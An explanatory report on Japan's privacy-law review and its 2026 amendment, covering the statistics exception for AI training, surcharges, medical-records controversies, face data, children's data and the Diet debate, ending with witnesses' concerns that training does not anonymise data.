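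In April 2024 the business group Keidanren and its partners warned that a review every three years could bring one new restriction after another, before companies had time to make use of the existing rules. In July the Japan Association of New Economy, which represents many internet companies, said it strongly opposed surcharges. It argued that they would make companies still more reluctant to use data, and that success abroad did not prove they would work in Japan. It also said it was unclear which violations the PPC had in mind.

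A later submission to the PPC answered the first argument by pointing out that the United States has civil penalties for privacy violations and also leads the world in using data. The comparison shows that penalties and heavy data use can coexist, but not how cautious Japanese companies would react. The PPC could, however, fix the association's complaint about vague targets by listing the targets.

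The association also gave examples of how the consent rules hindered businesses. An online shop needed the customer's consent to pass order details to a card company for an identity check. Payment companies needed consent to share data about fraud, which made fraud harder to stop. The association said that businesses often gave up on such projects, and that the PPC's advice desk simply told them to get consent.

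The PPC received 2,448 public comments on the interim report, from 72 organisations and 1,659 individuals. According to the PPC's paper of 22 January 2025, 1,486 of the comments dealt with generative AI and only 52 with surcharges. The figures do not show how many commenters wanted looser rules for AI and how many wanted stricter ones.

The PPC asked an expert panel to consider surcharges and group lawsuits, and the panel met seven times between July and December 2024. Its report of 25 December identified four types of violation that might justify a surcharge, but set out the arguments on both sides without settling them.

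### What consent is for

Business groups had also asked the PPC to discuss the basic purpose of the law before its details. In November and December 2024, PPC staff questioned 11 experts and 17 organisations. The staff's summary describes two main views of why people should have a say in how their data is used.

On one view, consent helps prevent companies from using personal data unfairly. A customer who learns that her bank will use her spending records to judge loan applications can refuse, and so avoid an unfair decision. If the bank only calculates average spending in each city, the result does not affect her individually, so asking for her consent does little to protect her. On the other view, people have a right to decide what happens to information about them, whether or not its use harms them. Some supporters of this right accepted limits where society had a strong need for the data,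 while others thought a person should be able to refuse any use.

The choice between these views largely determines whether AI training should need consent. The majority argued against requiring it on the grounds that a trained model contains no personal information. AI specialists added that a few people's refusals would hardly change a model, but finding and deleting everything about those people in the training data would be extremely hard. They thought it more realistic to control what the model outputs. Those willing to do without consent agreed that other safeguards, such as openness and limits on the purpose, had to replace it.

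The PPC moved towards the first view. In the interim report it had justified exceptions to consent by their benefit to society. In January 2025 it added another possible ground, that a use does not directly affect an individual's rights and interests. An ordinary commercial AI project could meet this test without serving any public purpose.

### The proposal of February 2025

On 5 February the PPC developed this idea into a proposal for a statistics exception. Organisations would be able to share personal data, or collect sensitive information that was already public, without consent if they used it only to produce statistics or comparable general results. The exception would cover AI development that "can be regarded as" producing statistics, a phrase the PPC left for later rules to explain.

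The organisations would have to publish their names and what they planned to produce. An organisation supplying data would need a written agreement with the recipient that limited use of the data to this purpose. Recipients and collectors could not use the data for anything else or pass it on.

This would largely solve the problem that the OpenAI warning exposed. A developer could collect the review that mentions the waiter's epilepsy, and the proposed conditions would not require it to remove the passage before training. Watanabe nevertheless sees the two policies as consistent, because the government later told the Diet that it would require recipients to remove data they did not need. That requirement brings the policies closer, but the 2023 warning had asked OpenAI to remove or de-identify all the sensitive information it found, even if it was useful for training.

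The PPC proposed other exceptions on the same day. A booking website could pass a guest's name to the hotel without separate consent, since the guest plainly expects it. Organisations protecting public health would not need consent if they had good reason, even where asking was possible. The exception for academic research, which already covered universities, would be extended to ordinary hospitals. This last change would not help the Osaka company with its chatbot, because the PPC's guidelines do not count product development as academic research.

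A second paper, on 19 February, dealt with risks such as tracking people by their facial features. The PPC combined its proposals in a paper dated 5 March and began publishing summaries of the responses.

### What the submissions asked for

By 16 April 2025, eight experts and 22 organisations had responded. The PPC listed them but did not say who made which comment, although some comments match texts that respondents published elsewhere.

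Companies and technology groups mostly welcomed the statistics exception and wanted it to be broad. One commenter asked the PPC to treat AI, including generative AI, as equivalent to statistics unless it identified a reason not to. Others objected to the conditions. They feared that announcing a project in advance would reveal business secrets or attract hostile press coverage, and they wanted standard terms and conditions to count as a written agreement. In its opinion of 15 April, Keidanren said that the review had at last reached its starting line, but that the PPC had left most of the practical detail to later rules.

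One commenter who favoured wider use admitted that it is hard to remove personal information from a model completely. If the exception covered only models that contained no personal information, developers might have to anonymise their data first, as under the 2015 route. The commenter proposed allowing the training but preventing the model from revealing personal information. This is workable, but it weakens the PPC's reason for not requiring consent, which was that the results no longer relate to particular people. Another respondent, broadly in favour of the proposal, warned that generative AI might disclose private matters in its answers.

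Shimpo supported the exception in principle but found it unclear whether it covered fine-tuning, learning from users' conversations, or sending data to servers abroad. He also warned that a company could say it was collecting data for AI and then load the names into a retrieval system to create a searchable customer list. He wanted technical controls, audits and continued monitoring to prevent such abuse.

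Comments from a consumer's point of view were divided. Some rejected the exception as premature and wanted the government to license or register the companies using it. Others would accept it if it came with surcharges and group lawsuits. They reasoned that nobody can know in advance whether a recipient will keep its promise, so the recipient must expect to pay if it breaks that promise, and the people affected must be able to obtain compensation. One respondent who praised the PPC's proposals as a balanced package said these parts were inseparable.

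The strongest objection concerned medical records and probably came from one or more of the national associations of doctors, dentists and pharmacists, all of which responded. Those objecting pointed out that medical staff handle records strictly even when treating patients, yet the proposal would let hospitals pass on named records for other uses without consent. They asked who would check that the results no longer related to individuals, and warned of damage to trust between doctors and patients. None of the 17 organisations at the hearings in late 2024 represented doctors or hospitals, so the PPC developed the proposal without hearing this objection in that round.

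A legal submission, probably from the Japan Federation of Bar Associations, proposed that the APPI recognise a right to control information about oneself and a right to withdraw consent. But it also proposed a general clause that would permit use without consent, as European law can, when the need for the data outweighed the harm to the person. This would give companies more flexibility than the PPC's list of exceptions, but they would have to weigh the need against the harm themselves and defend their decision.

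Another respondent accused the PPC of using its own test only to relax the consent rules. If consent matters less where data has no direct effect on a person, the respondent argued, it should matter more where there is one. Profiling, the use of data to predict someone's character or behaviour, can have such an effect, but the PPC had put off new rules on it. The criticism is fair, since the PPC had itself named the spread of profiling as a reason for updating the law.

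### The Cabinet's data policy and the PPC's final plan

The government did not introduce the bill planned for 2025. Shimpo describes a review with many complications and mentions business opposition to surcharges. On 13 June 2025 the Cabinet adopted a basic policy on the use of data, along with several related plans. The policy called for an early APPI bill and a separate bill on data use for the next ordinary Diet session. It proposed combining looser consent rules with stronger enforcement in one balanced package that would not unduly discourage business.

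The Cabinet therefore supported a bargain that the PPC had already proposed. On 9 January 2026 the PPC published its final policy, which kept both sides of the bargain but scaled back the proposed enforcement measures.

| Subject | Earlier in the review | Policy of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics exception | Proposed in February 2025 | Kept, with its scope left to PPC rules |
| Surcharges | Four types of violation identified; experts divided | Kept for listed violations affecting more than 1,000 people; misuse of data obtained under the statistics exception added |
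| Companies that save money by neglecting a suspected data leak | Suggested as a target for surcharges | Not on the list |
| Lawsuits by consumer groups | Recommended by the PPC in March 2025 | Dropped for now |
| Contractors | Not in the interim report; raised in January 2025 | Barred from using a client's data beyond the job; fewer duties if they only follow instructions |
| Simpler reporting of data leaks | Proposed | Left for further study |

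The PPC said it dropped group lawsuits because of relations between the parties concerned and unresolved questions about how such lawsuits would fit the APPI's purpose. It hoped that consumer groups would instead pass on people's concerns to companies, and promised to improve its telephone advice line. Business groups had strongly opposed the lawsuits. Some supporters of the exception had insisted on a package that included both group lawsuits and surcharges. They did not get the lawsuits, but they did get surcharges, including one for abusing the exception.

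The February 2025 proposal had barred anyone who collected public sensitive information from passing it on. In slides dated 27 January 2026, the PPC clarified that a collector could supply it to another organisation if that transfer also met the exception's conditions. A specialist could therefore collect web pages and sell them to an AI developer, as Article 30-4 had allowed under copyright law since 2019. The PPC also confirmed that a recipient could acquire sensitive information through such a transfer without consent, so the Osaka company might be able to obtain the hospital's records this way.

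The PPC had still not defined which AI development counts as producing statistics. It planned to do so in rules written after the Diet passed the bill, the arrangement Keidanren had complained about the previous April.

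## What the 2026 privacy amendment permits and forbids

The Diet passed the PPC's plan into law as Act No. 56 of 2026. When its main provisions take effect, organisations will have two new permissions to handle personal data without consent in order to produce statistics or train some AI models. One lets them collect sensitive information that is already public. The other lets them share personal data with each other, whether or not it is public. The PPC will be able to impose a surcharge on a business that abuses either permission.

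Businesses could already produce statistics from their own customers' data. Watanabe explains in an April 2026 commentary on the bill that a statistic nobody can link to a particular person is not information about an individual. Businesses had difficulty obtaining data that required consent. The amendment removes the consent requirement for certain projects and restricts what organisations can do with the data afterwards.

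### What counts as producing statistics

The bill did not name generative AI, as Watanabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI*. An AI project can use the exception only if its activity meets all five conditions in Article 2(13), which defines the production of statistics and comparable results. The examples below come from Watanabe's July newsletter on the finished Act.

| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that does not |
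|---|---|---|
| It uses a large body of information | Studying purchases by 100,000 people | Judging one person's creditworthiness |
| It extracts elements of that information and classifies, compares or otherwise analyses them | Sorting data by age group and region | Building a profile of one person |
| It produces information about trends or properties of the whole | Patterns of disease or spending | A guess at one person's medical history |
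| The result is not information about an individual | A statistical table or a general-purpose AI model | A personal score or rating |
| PPC rules identify it as posing little risk to people's rights and interests | Anonymous statistical analysis | Analysis meant for discrimination, selection or soliciting customers |

The amendment's wording on extraction and analysis closely resembles the definition of data analysis in copyright law, so training a model is likely to count as analysis under both laws. But the privacy exception depends on what the analysis produces, while Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act depends on whether anyone intends to enjoy the works.

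The result has to describe the data as a whole, as in "People in their sixties buy more painkillers in winter." A conclusion about one person, such as "Ms Sato probably has arthritis," does not qualify.

The result must not be information about an individual, and this condition can exclude even a table. If a table shows one case of a rare disease in a village of 300 people, the neighbours may know whose case it is. Watanabe lists such finely divided results among those the amendment is unlikely to allow.

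AI models are harder to judge because they sometimes repeat their training data. The government told the Diet that developers would have to process personal information until the result no longer concerned individuals. It promised PPC rules requiring measures to stop anyone from restoring the original information. It said a developer who had taken the necessary and reasonable technical measures would not automatically break the rules if a link to a person remained, for example through a rare combination of traits.

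Without that assurance, few developers could safely rely on the exception, because no general method can prove that a model retains nothing about a person. But the assurance also means that a developer that took reasonable precautions may stay within the law even if its model reveals a private fact about someone. Anyone who deliberately restores the information acquires it improperly, and using it for another purpose violates the exception's conditions.

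The PPC can use its rules under the last condition to narrow the exception, but not to extend it to personal scores, because the Act excludes results about individuals.

### Which AI work can qualify

The government confirmed in the Diet that producing statistics can include developing AI. Watanabe advises companies to check each stage of a project separately, because calling something "AI training" does not bring it within the exception.

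General pre-training is the clearest example of work that can qualify. A developer trains a model on millions of documents to give it a general ability to use Japanese. Scoring job applicants normally does not qualify, because each score is information about one applicant.

Fine-tuning may or may not count as use of information about an individual. A developer might train a model further on thousands of medical questions so that it learns the vocabulary. But Watanabe thinks that training it on one customer's preferences and browsing history may count as such use. The same applies to a retrieval system that searches customers' files and gives answers about each customer.

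Models that make predictions about people raise a harder problem. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 scans to recognise tumours. The model learns general patterns, but when a doctor uses it on a new patient, the result is about that patient. One could treat training as producing a general result and apply the ordinary privacy rules when the doctor uses the model.

Under that approach, the exception would cover almost any predictive model, including one built to score borrowers, because the model's parameters also describe general patterns. If the intended use counts as well, the exception would exclude the credit model but might also exclude useful medical ones. Watanabe's examples suggest that the intended use counts. He says that AI that infers a person's creditworthiness, political leanings or medical history falls outside the exception or is at high risk of doing so, and that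 AI that estimates a person's health risks and shows them to that person needs careful examination.

### Collecting sensitive information that is already public

Article 30-2(1) lets a business collect sensitive information without consent if the information is already public and the business intends to use it only to produce statistics or to supply it to someone else under the exception. The business must publish its name and what it plans to do before collecting the information.

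Information counts as already public if it is public when the business collects it. Watanabe's slides on the Act, *令和8年改正個人情報保護法* (2026), give the examples of a medical history in someone's own public profile and sensitive details in a newspaper article. Information from a closed database does not qualify, even if the same facts are public elsewhere.

This permission is broader than the APPI's existing exception for published information, because it does not matter who made the information public.

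The business must keep its notice available for as long as it handles the information. It must normally announce substantial changes to the project in advance, but it can report a change of company name promptly afterwards. Watanabe expects notices to include the sources of the data, the kind of information, the intended results, any plans to share the information and a contact point. AI developers may find it difficult to keep a notice accurate because they often change their training data and aims during a project.

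The business can use the information only as its notice describes. It cannot pass the information to its sales department or use it to assess job applicants. The permission removes only the consent requirement in Article 20(2), so the APPI's ban on obtaining information by deception still applies.

### Sharing data between organisations

Article 30-2(5) lets organisations share personal data, including unpublished data, without consent. On 12 May 2026 the responsible minister told the lower house that a local government could obtain unpublished medical histories, with names, to produce statistics. National bodies, companies and sole traders can also rely on the article.

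The main conditions are these:

- The recipient must handle the data only to produce statistics or comparable general results.
- The supplier and the recipient must both publish their names and what the recipient will produce. The recipient has to keep its notice available, and both normally have to announce changes in advance.
- They must agree in writing or electronically that they are sharing the data under Article 30-2(5).
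- The recipient cannot use the exception to pass the data to another organisation, and generally cannot pass it on in other ways.
- The recipient must keep the data secure and supervise any employees and contractors who handle it.
- A foreign recipient must have data protection arrangements that meet the PPC's standards. The parties have to keep equivalent protection in place and publish information about it.

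A firm that collects public posts itself can supply them to a developer, but the developer cannot use the exception to supply them to anyone else. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act has no similar limit, so a data set that companies could keep passing on under copyright law may have to stop at the second company because it contains personal data.

Many companies train AI on servers abroad, but the government told the Diet that the exception would not relax the existing rules on foreign data transfers. If a foreign government might gain access to the data, the organisation would need to inform people and get their consent, or have contracts and supervision that can manage the risk.

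Article 31-3 creates a similar permission for information that relates to people but does not identify them by itself. For example, an advertising company might hold browsing histories labelled only with cookie numbers, which a shop could match to its customers' names. If the advertising company expects the shop to do this, the current law requires it to confirm that those customers have consented. Article 31-3 will let the companies share the histories to produce statistics without the customers' consent. If the shop then holds the histories as personal data, it will face similar limits on using and sharing them.

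The Act does not require suppliers to remove names or otherwise alter data before sharing it. The government said such a requirement would be too great a burden for hospitals and others whose records contain a lot of free text. But suppliers may share only data that the recipient needs for its project. If names are clearly unnecessary and easy to delete, the government considers it illegal to leave them in through carelessness.

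People will have no general right to keep their data out of a project. The minister said that finding a notice does not by itself entitle someone to tell the supplier not to use their information. The notices can help people and the PPC find out what organisations are doing, but unlike a request for consent, they do not give people a choice.

An organisation that only wants help with its own analysis can still hire a contractor, in which case neither has to publish a notice. The exception is more useful when the recipient wants to build its own product or combine records from several independent organisations.

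### A hospital shares its scans

Suppose a hospital in Kobe has 30,000 chest scans with doctors' notes, and a developer wants to train a model on the typical signs of lung disease. The developer wants the original records because anonymised ones might lack rare details.

Under the exception, the hospital and the developer would publish notices about the project and sign an agreement. If each scan carries the patient's name in a separate field, the hospital should delete the name, because the developer does not need it. Names in the doctors' notes are harder to find, and the hospital has no general duty to remove them all beforehand. The developer would still have to keep them secure and prevent the finished model from revealing them.

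The developer could not pass the scans to another AI company or use them to sell treatments to the patients. An employee who looked up a famous patient out of curiosity would also be misusing the data. The developer could sell the finished model if it contained no information about individuals, because the limits on sharing apply to the data the developer received.

The exception does not remove doctors' duty of confidentiality. The health ministry told the Diet that following the exception's conditions would count in favour of a disclosure but would not automatically justify it. The hospital would have to consider all the circumstances, so it could comply with the APPI and still be unsure whether its doctors may release the scans. The developer would also need to check that the PPC's rules cover a model intended for diagnosing patients.

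### A firm collects public posts about illness

A firm in Fukuoka plans to collect five million public posts and use them to train a language model that can interpret descriptions of symptoms in everyday Japanese. One post is by a woman describing her own depression, and another is by a man describing his neighbour's stroke.

Under the current law, the firm can normally collect only the woman's post without consent. Under the new permission, it can collect both after publishing a notice about the project. It cannot collect messages from a closed patients' group, even if some members have told the same stories publicly.

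The firm could then supply the posts to an AI developer if both met the conditions for sharing. But it would break the law if its marketing department used the posts to find people with diabetes and advertise food supplements to them. That use concerns particular people, so the exception does not apply, even though the posts are public.

Watanabe thinks the precautions in the PPC's 2023 warning to OpenAI, including stopping collection on request, will remain useful guidance. They give people some protection, but less than a statutory right to be left out would.

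### A lender builds credit scores

A lender could not use the exception to obtain purchase records from supermarket chains, match them to its loan applicants and give each applicant a score. Although the lender would analyse a large body of data, each score would be information about an individual. Watanabe also says the amendment is unlikely to permit matching data about the same person across several services.

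A lender might be able to obtain named customer records from supermarkets to produce a table showing how spending on food changes with age and region. It could not then keep the named records and use them to assess borrowers. It would normally need the customers' consent to obtain data from the supermarkets for decisions about individuals.

The lender could instead train a general credit model on the supermarket data and then apply it to information that applicants provide themselves. It could argue that the training produced only general patterns. But it always intended to judge individuals, and Watanabe considers such projects outside the exception or at high risk of falling outside it. The PPC's rules will need to clarify whether the exception covers them.

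A lender kept out of the exception could still score people using data it has obtained lawfully for that purpose. When members of the Diet asked about using AI results in lending, hiring and insurance, the government pointed to the APPI's existing ban on improper use and to discrimination laws in particular fields.

### The surcharge

Under the current law, a business may be able to keep the money it made from a violation if it stops after the PPC issues a recommendation or order. The amendment will let the PPC take that money through a surcharge, which is not a criminal penalty. Baker McKenzie (2026) and PwC call the surcharge an "administrative fine" in English.

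Four kinds of conduct can lead to a surcharge:

- improper use of personal information, such as supplying it to someone likely to use it for a crime or unlawful discrimination;
- obtaining personal information by deception or other improper means, and using it;
- giving personal data to a third party without consent where no exception applies;
- breaking the conditions of the statistics exception, such as selling data received for AI training.

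The violation must also affect more than 1,000 people and cause more than minor harm to their rights and interests. The business must have failed to take due care to prevent it. These conditions exclude small mistakes and give a careful company some protection if an employee or business partner misuses data.

The government discussed a case in which an organisation supplies data to a developer that promises to use it to train AI but secretly builds profiles of individuals. The supplier would probably not have to pay if it took due care, but it might if it simply accepted the developer's promise. Watanabe recommends that suppliers obtain a written description of the project, keep a record of how they assessed it, reserve the right to audit the developer, and check regularly that the developer is following its notice.

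The amount is based on the money or other benefits that a business received in return for the violation. It can also include payment for stopping a violation, such as fees a website charges people to remove private information it published illegally.

Suppose a developer receives records of 40,000 patients under the statistics exception and sells copies to three supplement companies for 12 million yen each instead of training a model. The basic surcharge would be 36 million yen (3 × 12 million), regardless of the developer's turnover. If the records covered only 900 patients, the PPC could not impose a surcharge, though it could use its other powers.

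The surcharge is higher for a business that has received a surcharge order before and lower for one that reports its own violation. It may be hard to calculate without a direct sale. For example, if the developer used the records to improve its own advertising, the PPC would have to work out how much of the developer's income came from the violation. A supplier that gave data away might have no gain on which to base a surcharge.

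A surcharge that takes only the gains is a weak deterrent if businesses expect to escape detection. If the developer in the example had a 50% chance of being caught, its expected surcharge would be 18 million yen, half of what it earned. The possibility of criminal charges and damage to its reputation may still deter it.

The surcharge's deterrent effect also depends on whether businesses can deduct it from their taxable income. In its tax reform request for the 2027 financial year, the PPC has asked for this deduction to be disallowed. At an illustrative tax rate of 30%, the developer would pay 10.8 million yen in tax on its sales, ignoring its costs. If it could deduct the surcharge, it would recover that tax and end up where it would have been had it never sold the data. Without the deduction, it would be 10.8 million yen worse off.

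Poor security alone cannot lead to a surcharge. If criminals steal a million customers' records from a company's unprotected database, the company will not have to pay a surcharge, even if it saved money by neglecting security. The omission of security failures was one of the main points of dispute in the Diet.

The amendment strengthens the PPC's other powers. Besides ordering a business to stop a violation, the PPC will be able to order it to tell people about the violation or take other steps to protect them. It will also be able to ask cloud companies, web hosts and others whose services support a violation to help end it. Watanabe's April commentary notes that it is still unclear how such a request would affect a company's legal liability.

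### Other exceptions to consent

The amendment relaxes the consent rules for some uses unrelated to statistics. Organisations that need information to protect life, property or public health will be able to proceed without consent whenever they have reasonable grounds for not asking, not only when consent is difficult to obtain. This could help banks share information about fraud, for example, even when they could contact the suspected fraudster.

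Another exception covers uses that plainly match what a person expects. For example, a bank can pass a customer's details to a foreign bank to complete a transfer the customer requested. The exception can include sensitive information, such as health details needed for a medical tourism trip. A clause hidden in general terms and conditions will not be enough to show that customers expect a use. Watanabe says a bank could not rely on a transfer request to justify using the customer's details for marketing or AI training.

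The amendment also extends the academic research exception to hospitals, as the PPC had proposed. A company can take part in genuine joint research with them, but work will not qualify for the exception just because the contract is called a research agreement.

### Contractors, face data and children

The amendment directly forbids contractors to use a client's personal data beyond the job they were hired to do. Until now, the APPI has controlled this mainly through the client's duty to supervise its contractors. For example, a company that runs a hospital's appointment chatbot will itself break the law if it trains a general model on patients' messages without another legal basis, even if it says the aim is to "improve the service".

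Contractors that only follow detailed instructions, such as firms that scan or print documents, will be exempt from some of the APPI's duties if their contracts meet certain requirements. An AI company that decides for itself how to analyse users' conversations is unlikely to qualify.

The new rules on biometric data mainly concern face recognition. They apply when a system converts facial features into a code for identifying someone, in circumstances where people may not notice. They do not cover ordinary photographs or cameras that only count people in a crowd. A developer training an image model on street photographs is therefore subject only to the APPI's ordinary rules, unless it also creates codes to identify the people in them.

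A business using such codes will have to tell people who it is, why it uses the data, which physical features it records and how they can make requests. A sign saying only "face recognition in use" will not be enough. People will generally be able to ask the business to stop using their data even if the business has done nothing illegal. The business may need to scan a person's face again to find their record, and the government says businesses can do so temporarily for that purpose. Businesses will no longer be able to share face data through the APPI's opt-out route.

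When the law requires consent or notice for the data of a child under 16, businesses will generally have to get consent from, or notify, a parent or other legal representative. They will also have to give priority to the child's best interests. It will be easier to request that a business stop using a child's data, though the business can refuse in some cases, including when stopping would seriously disrupt its work.

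The Act does not specify how an online service should check users' ages, but the government plans to give examples in guidelines. Asking users to tick a box confirming their age may be enough for a low-risk service, but Watanabe warns that a company could not rely on this if it knew, or could easily tell, that a user was under 16. Requiring identity documents from everyone would create another privacy problem.

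### Data brokers, leaks and criminal penalties

Several of the remaining changes target the trade in contact lists. A business that shares personal data through the opt-out route will have to check who is receiving it and why. A recipient that lies about either can face a non-criminal fine of up to 100,000 yen. The amendment also forbids businesses from obtaining contact details by deception or using them in ways likely to encourage illegal or improper conduct, even when the details do not identify a person on their own. This could apply to email addresses, telephone numbers and some online identifiers.

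After a data leak, a business will no longer have to notify each affected person if the risk is low under PPC rules and the business takes other suitable steps. This could apply, for example, when a company sends a file to a trusted business partner by mistake and confirms that the partner has deleted it.

The amendment makes it a crime to obtain personal information by deception, violence, threats or interference with the holder's control over it, if the offender intends to make an improper profit or harm someone. Watanabe's April commentary suggests that the new offence could cover people who get around access controls or exploit weaknesses in a computer system. Existing offences of wrongfully supplying personal information will also cover people who intend to cause harm, such as an employee who leaks a customer's address out of revenge.

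The amendment raises the maximum penalties for those existing offences. Watanabe's two commentaries both give the current maximum as one year in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen, but they differ on the new maximum for private businesses. The April commentary gives three years or 5 million yen, while the July newsletter gives two years or 1 million yen.

### The companion bill on government data

The government also prepared a bill, outlined by the Cabinet Secretariat, to help businesses use data held by the state. A business would submit a plan for a service that benefits the public, and the responsible minister would decide whether to certify it. The certified business could then ask ministries for the data it needed and combine it with information from private companies. The provisions would take effect within 18 months of promulgation.

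Certification would not replace the APPI's rules. Before approving a plan, ministers could consult the PPC on whether it complied with privacy law, which would reduce legal uncertainty for businesses. The bill could therefore help carry out the AI Promotion Act's policy of sharing public data, but it would not give every AI developer access to government records. In a February 2026 lecture published by JIPDEC, a data protection body, the lawyer Yoichiro Itakura said the legislation would cover only general matters. The government was working separately on data in fields such as medicine, finance and education.

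### When the changes take effect

Some of the amendment's penalty provisions take effect on 17 January 2027, including the fine for lying to a business that shares data through the opt-out route. The main provisions include the statistics exception, the surcharge, and the new rules on contractors and face data. They take effect on a date the Cabinet will choose, no later than 16 July 2028. Until then, the older consent rules apply.

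The PPC cannot impose a surcharge for conduct before the new rules take effect. But if a business continues an illegal scheme after that date, the later conduct can count toward a surcharge.

Some existing consents and notices concerning children and face data will remain valid if they meet the new standards. The Act contains no similar arrangement for contractors, so a company with a ten-year cloud contract may need to amend it before the rules take effect. Once the rules are in force, the government must review the law every three years. It told the Diet it would look at how many notices organisations had published under the statistics exception and how often the PPC had issued guidance, recommendations and orders.

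## April to July 2026: the case for the amendment and the case against it

The Cabinet approved the privacy bill and sent it to the Diet on 7 April 2026. English-language reports gave different impressions of how much the bill would allow. According to MLex's *Japan cabinet approves bill to amend personal data law for parliament submission* (2026), it would make sensitive personal data easier to use for statistics, including AI training. DIGIT, a technology news site, mentioned a suggestion that sensitive health information would not be widely available.

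The government's answers in the Diet supported MLex's account, since the statistics exception would cover even the records of named patients. Much of the debate over the next three months was about whether the Diet should allow this.

### The minister's warning of an "AI colony"

Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister and a former emergency doctor, defended the bill at a press conference on 5 June, the week after the lower house passed it. He said AI was advancing quickly and he hoped people would understand that Japan had to hurry to develop it or end up as an "AI colony", the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reported.

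Stanciuc (2026), in *Japan risks becoming an 'AI colony', its digital minister warns*, interprets "AI colony" as a warning about sovereignty, in that a country that cannot build its own AI depends on systems and rules that others make. Stanciuc adds that, by the government's assessment, Japan trails other advanced economies and even some smaller ones, and that the gap has been widening.

Japan may need its own AI, but the case for the amendment also depends on whether looser consent rules would help to build it. Katsuya Uga, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Tokyo who advises a large law firm, argues this point better than the minister did. In an interview on 28 May, published as *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), Uga said that web crawlers can hardly avoid collecting sensitive information and that asking everyone for consent is unrealistic, so the companies that take the law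 most seriously are the ones that hold back. Developers who need large data sets from other organisations face the same difficulty.

This is a good reason to think the old rules put careful companies at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show how much of Japan's gap is due to those rules.

### How the parties voted

The lower house's committee questioned the government on 12 May and heard outside witnesses on 14 May, and votes followed on 21 and 26 May. Questioning in the upper house began on 17 June, witnesses appeared on 19 June, and votes followed on 8 and 10 July.

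The party positions in the table come from Watanabe's newsletters, Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law* and Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

| Party | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democratic Party and Japan Innovation Party (the governing parties) | For | Japan should make more use of data |
| Democratic Party for the People; Team Mirai | For | The same, with effective rules and enforcement to follow |
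| Centrist Reform Alliance (lower house) | Against | Organisations could share sensitive information, especially medical records, without consent |
| Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito (upper house) | Against | The changes could still disadvantage the public |
| Sanseito | Against | Digital sovereignty and economic security |
| Communist Party (upper house) | Against | The changes could disadvantage the public, and surcharges would not cover poor security |

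The Centrist Reform Alliance, which lower house members of the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito had formed earlier in the year, voted against the privacy bill but supported the companion bill on government data, which the upper house also passed on 10 July. It joined four parties that supported the privacy bill in proposing the lower house committee's supplementary resolution, and so had a part in shaping how the government would carry out the law.

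Before the upper house committee voted, the Constitutional Democrats, Komeito and the small parliamentary group Okinawa no Kaze proposed removing sensitive information from the statistics exception. A supermarket could still have shared its sales records with an AI developer, but a hospital would have needed its patients' consent. The committee rejected the proposal.

The proposal would have answered most of the objections about medical records. But developers crawling the web could still have broken the law simply by saving a page that mentions a stranger's illness, a problem the PPC's 2023 warning to OpenAI had exposed. A narrower change could have allowed developers to collect sensitive information that was already public while keeping consent for unpublished records. The government preferred to cover both kinds of information and rely on conditions.

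Opponents and lawyers described the bill's direction differently. In a June briefing on the Constitutional Democrats' website, the office of the politician Ryo Koriyama (2026) argued that earlier amendments had strengthened protection, but that this one could shift the law towards letting data circulate without the person's involvement. Baker McKenzie saw the bill as a more nuanced, risk-based approach. Watanabe regards the exception as an additional route with heavy conditions rather than a relaxation.

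Koriyama's history is slightly oversimplified, since the 2015 and 2020 amendments also allowed some uses of data without consent. Unlike the new provision, though, those earlier general provisions required organisations to alter the data first. For a patient whose hospital no longer needs consent to share their data, the new provision relaxes the law, regardless of the duties the recipient takes on in exchange.

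### Names in medical records

After the government confirmed on 12 May that the exception would cover raw medical data, members of the Centrist Reform Alliance repeatedly asked for a rule requiring suppliers to delete names and addresses first. The government objected that this would burden hospitals with many free-text notes, but acknowledged that deletion is easy when the data is structured, as in a table with a column for names.

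Matsumoto gave the example of scans that track a patient's pancreatic cancer. He said that a developer does not need the patient's name, and that the government would ask suppliers to remove whatever was plainly unnecessary.

Removing names from doctors' notes is a real burden, but that does not justify leaving out a duty to clear the name column. The government thinks this duty already follows from the rule that suppliers may share only what the recipient needs. Until the PPC publishes guidelines, hospitals must work out their obligation from an interpretation given in committee. An explicit rule for structured data would have been clearer for hospitals and patients, and would have added little work.

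Concern about raw data was not confined to the opposition. A Liberal Democratic member suggested separate guidelines for fields such as medicine, and wanted the government to recommend privacy-enhancing technologies, methods of analysing data while revealing less about the people in it. Watanabe lists the main ones that came up in the debate:

- *Differential privacy* adds random error to the data or results, so that overall patterns survive but nobody can reliably work out one person's details.
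- *Secure computation* allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it.
- *Federated learning* leaves the data where it is. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records, and only the changes to the model leave the building.
- *Synthetic data* consists of invented records with the same statistical properties as the real ones.

Developers can also filter personal details out of a model's answers, or try to make a finished model "unlearn" particular data. Watanabe reports that developers are advised to combine these methods, because each protects a different stage.

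Federated learning would answer much of the objection to sharing records, because hospitals would not have to share them. But each hospital would need suitable computers and staff, and the changes to a model can reveal something about the data used to make them. The Act does not require any of these methods, but the government said Japan was technically strong in this area and promised that the PPC would study how well the methods work and how to encourage them.

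### A general law looser than the medical one

Alliance members pointed out that the new exception would let any company obtain hospital records for AI development, whereas Japan's special law for medical data requires government certification. They called this a reversal, because the general law would be looser than the special law for one of the most sensitive kinds of data.

The government answered that the two laws have different purposes. The APPI applies to every field, and the exception covers only the production of statistics. The government also said that certification would be a barrier to entry and defeat the aim of getting more organisations to use data.

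The reply explains why the government did not want certification, but not why medical records needed it under one law and not the other. If certification protects patients from incompetent or dishonest recipients, they need that protection under both laws. If notices, contracts and surcharges are enough, it is unclear why the medical law still restricts who can take part.

The difference also affects patients' right to refuse under the medical law. If a patient tells her hospital not to pass her records to a certified body, the APPI would not require the hospital to leave her out of a data set it shared under the statistics exception. The hospital might choose to leave her out anyway, and doctors' duty of confidentiality might give it a reason to. The health ministry said the exception would not automatically override that duty.

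### Whether training makes data anonymous

The most technical objection came from witnesses in both houses, who warned that training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) does not anonymise the data. If the training data contains personal information, they argued, finishing the training does not remove it from the model. Someone might recover the data from the model or carry out a *membership inference attack*, which tests whether a particular record was in the training set. Such a test can be harmful even if it recovers no text. If every record in the set came from an HIV clinic, learning that a man's record was among them reveals his diagnosis.

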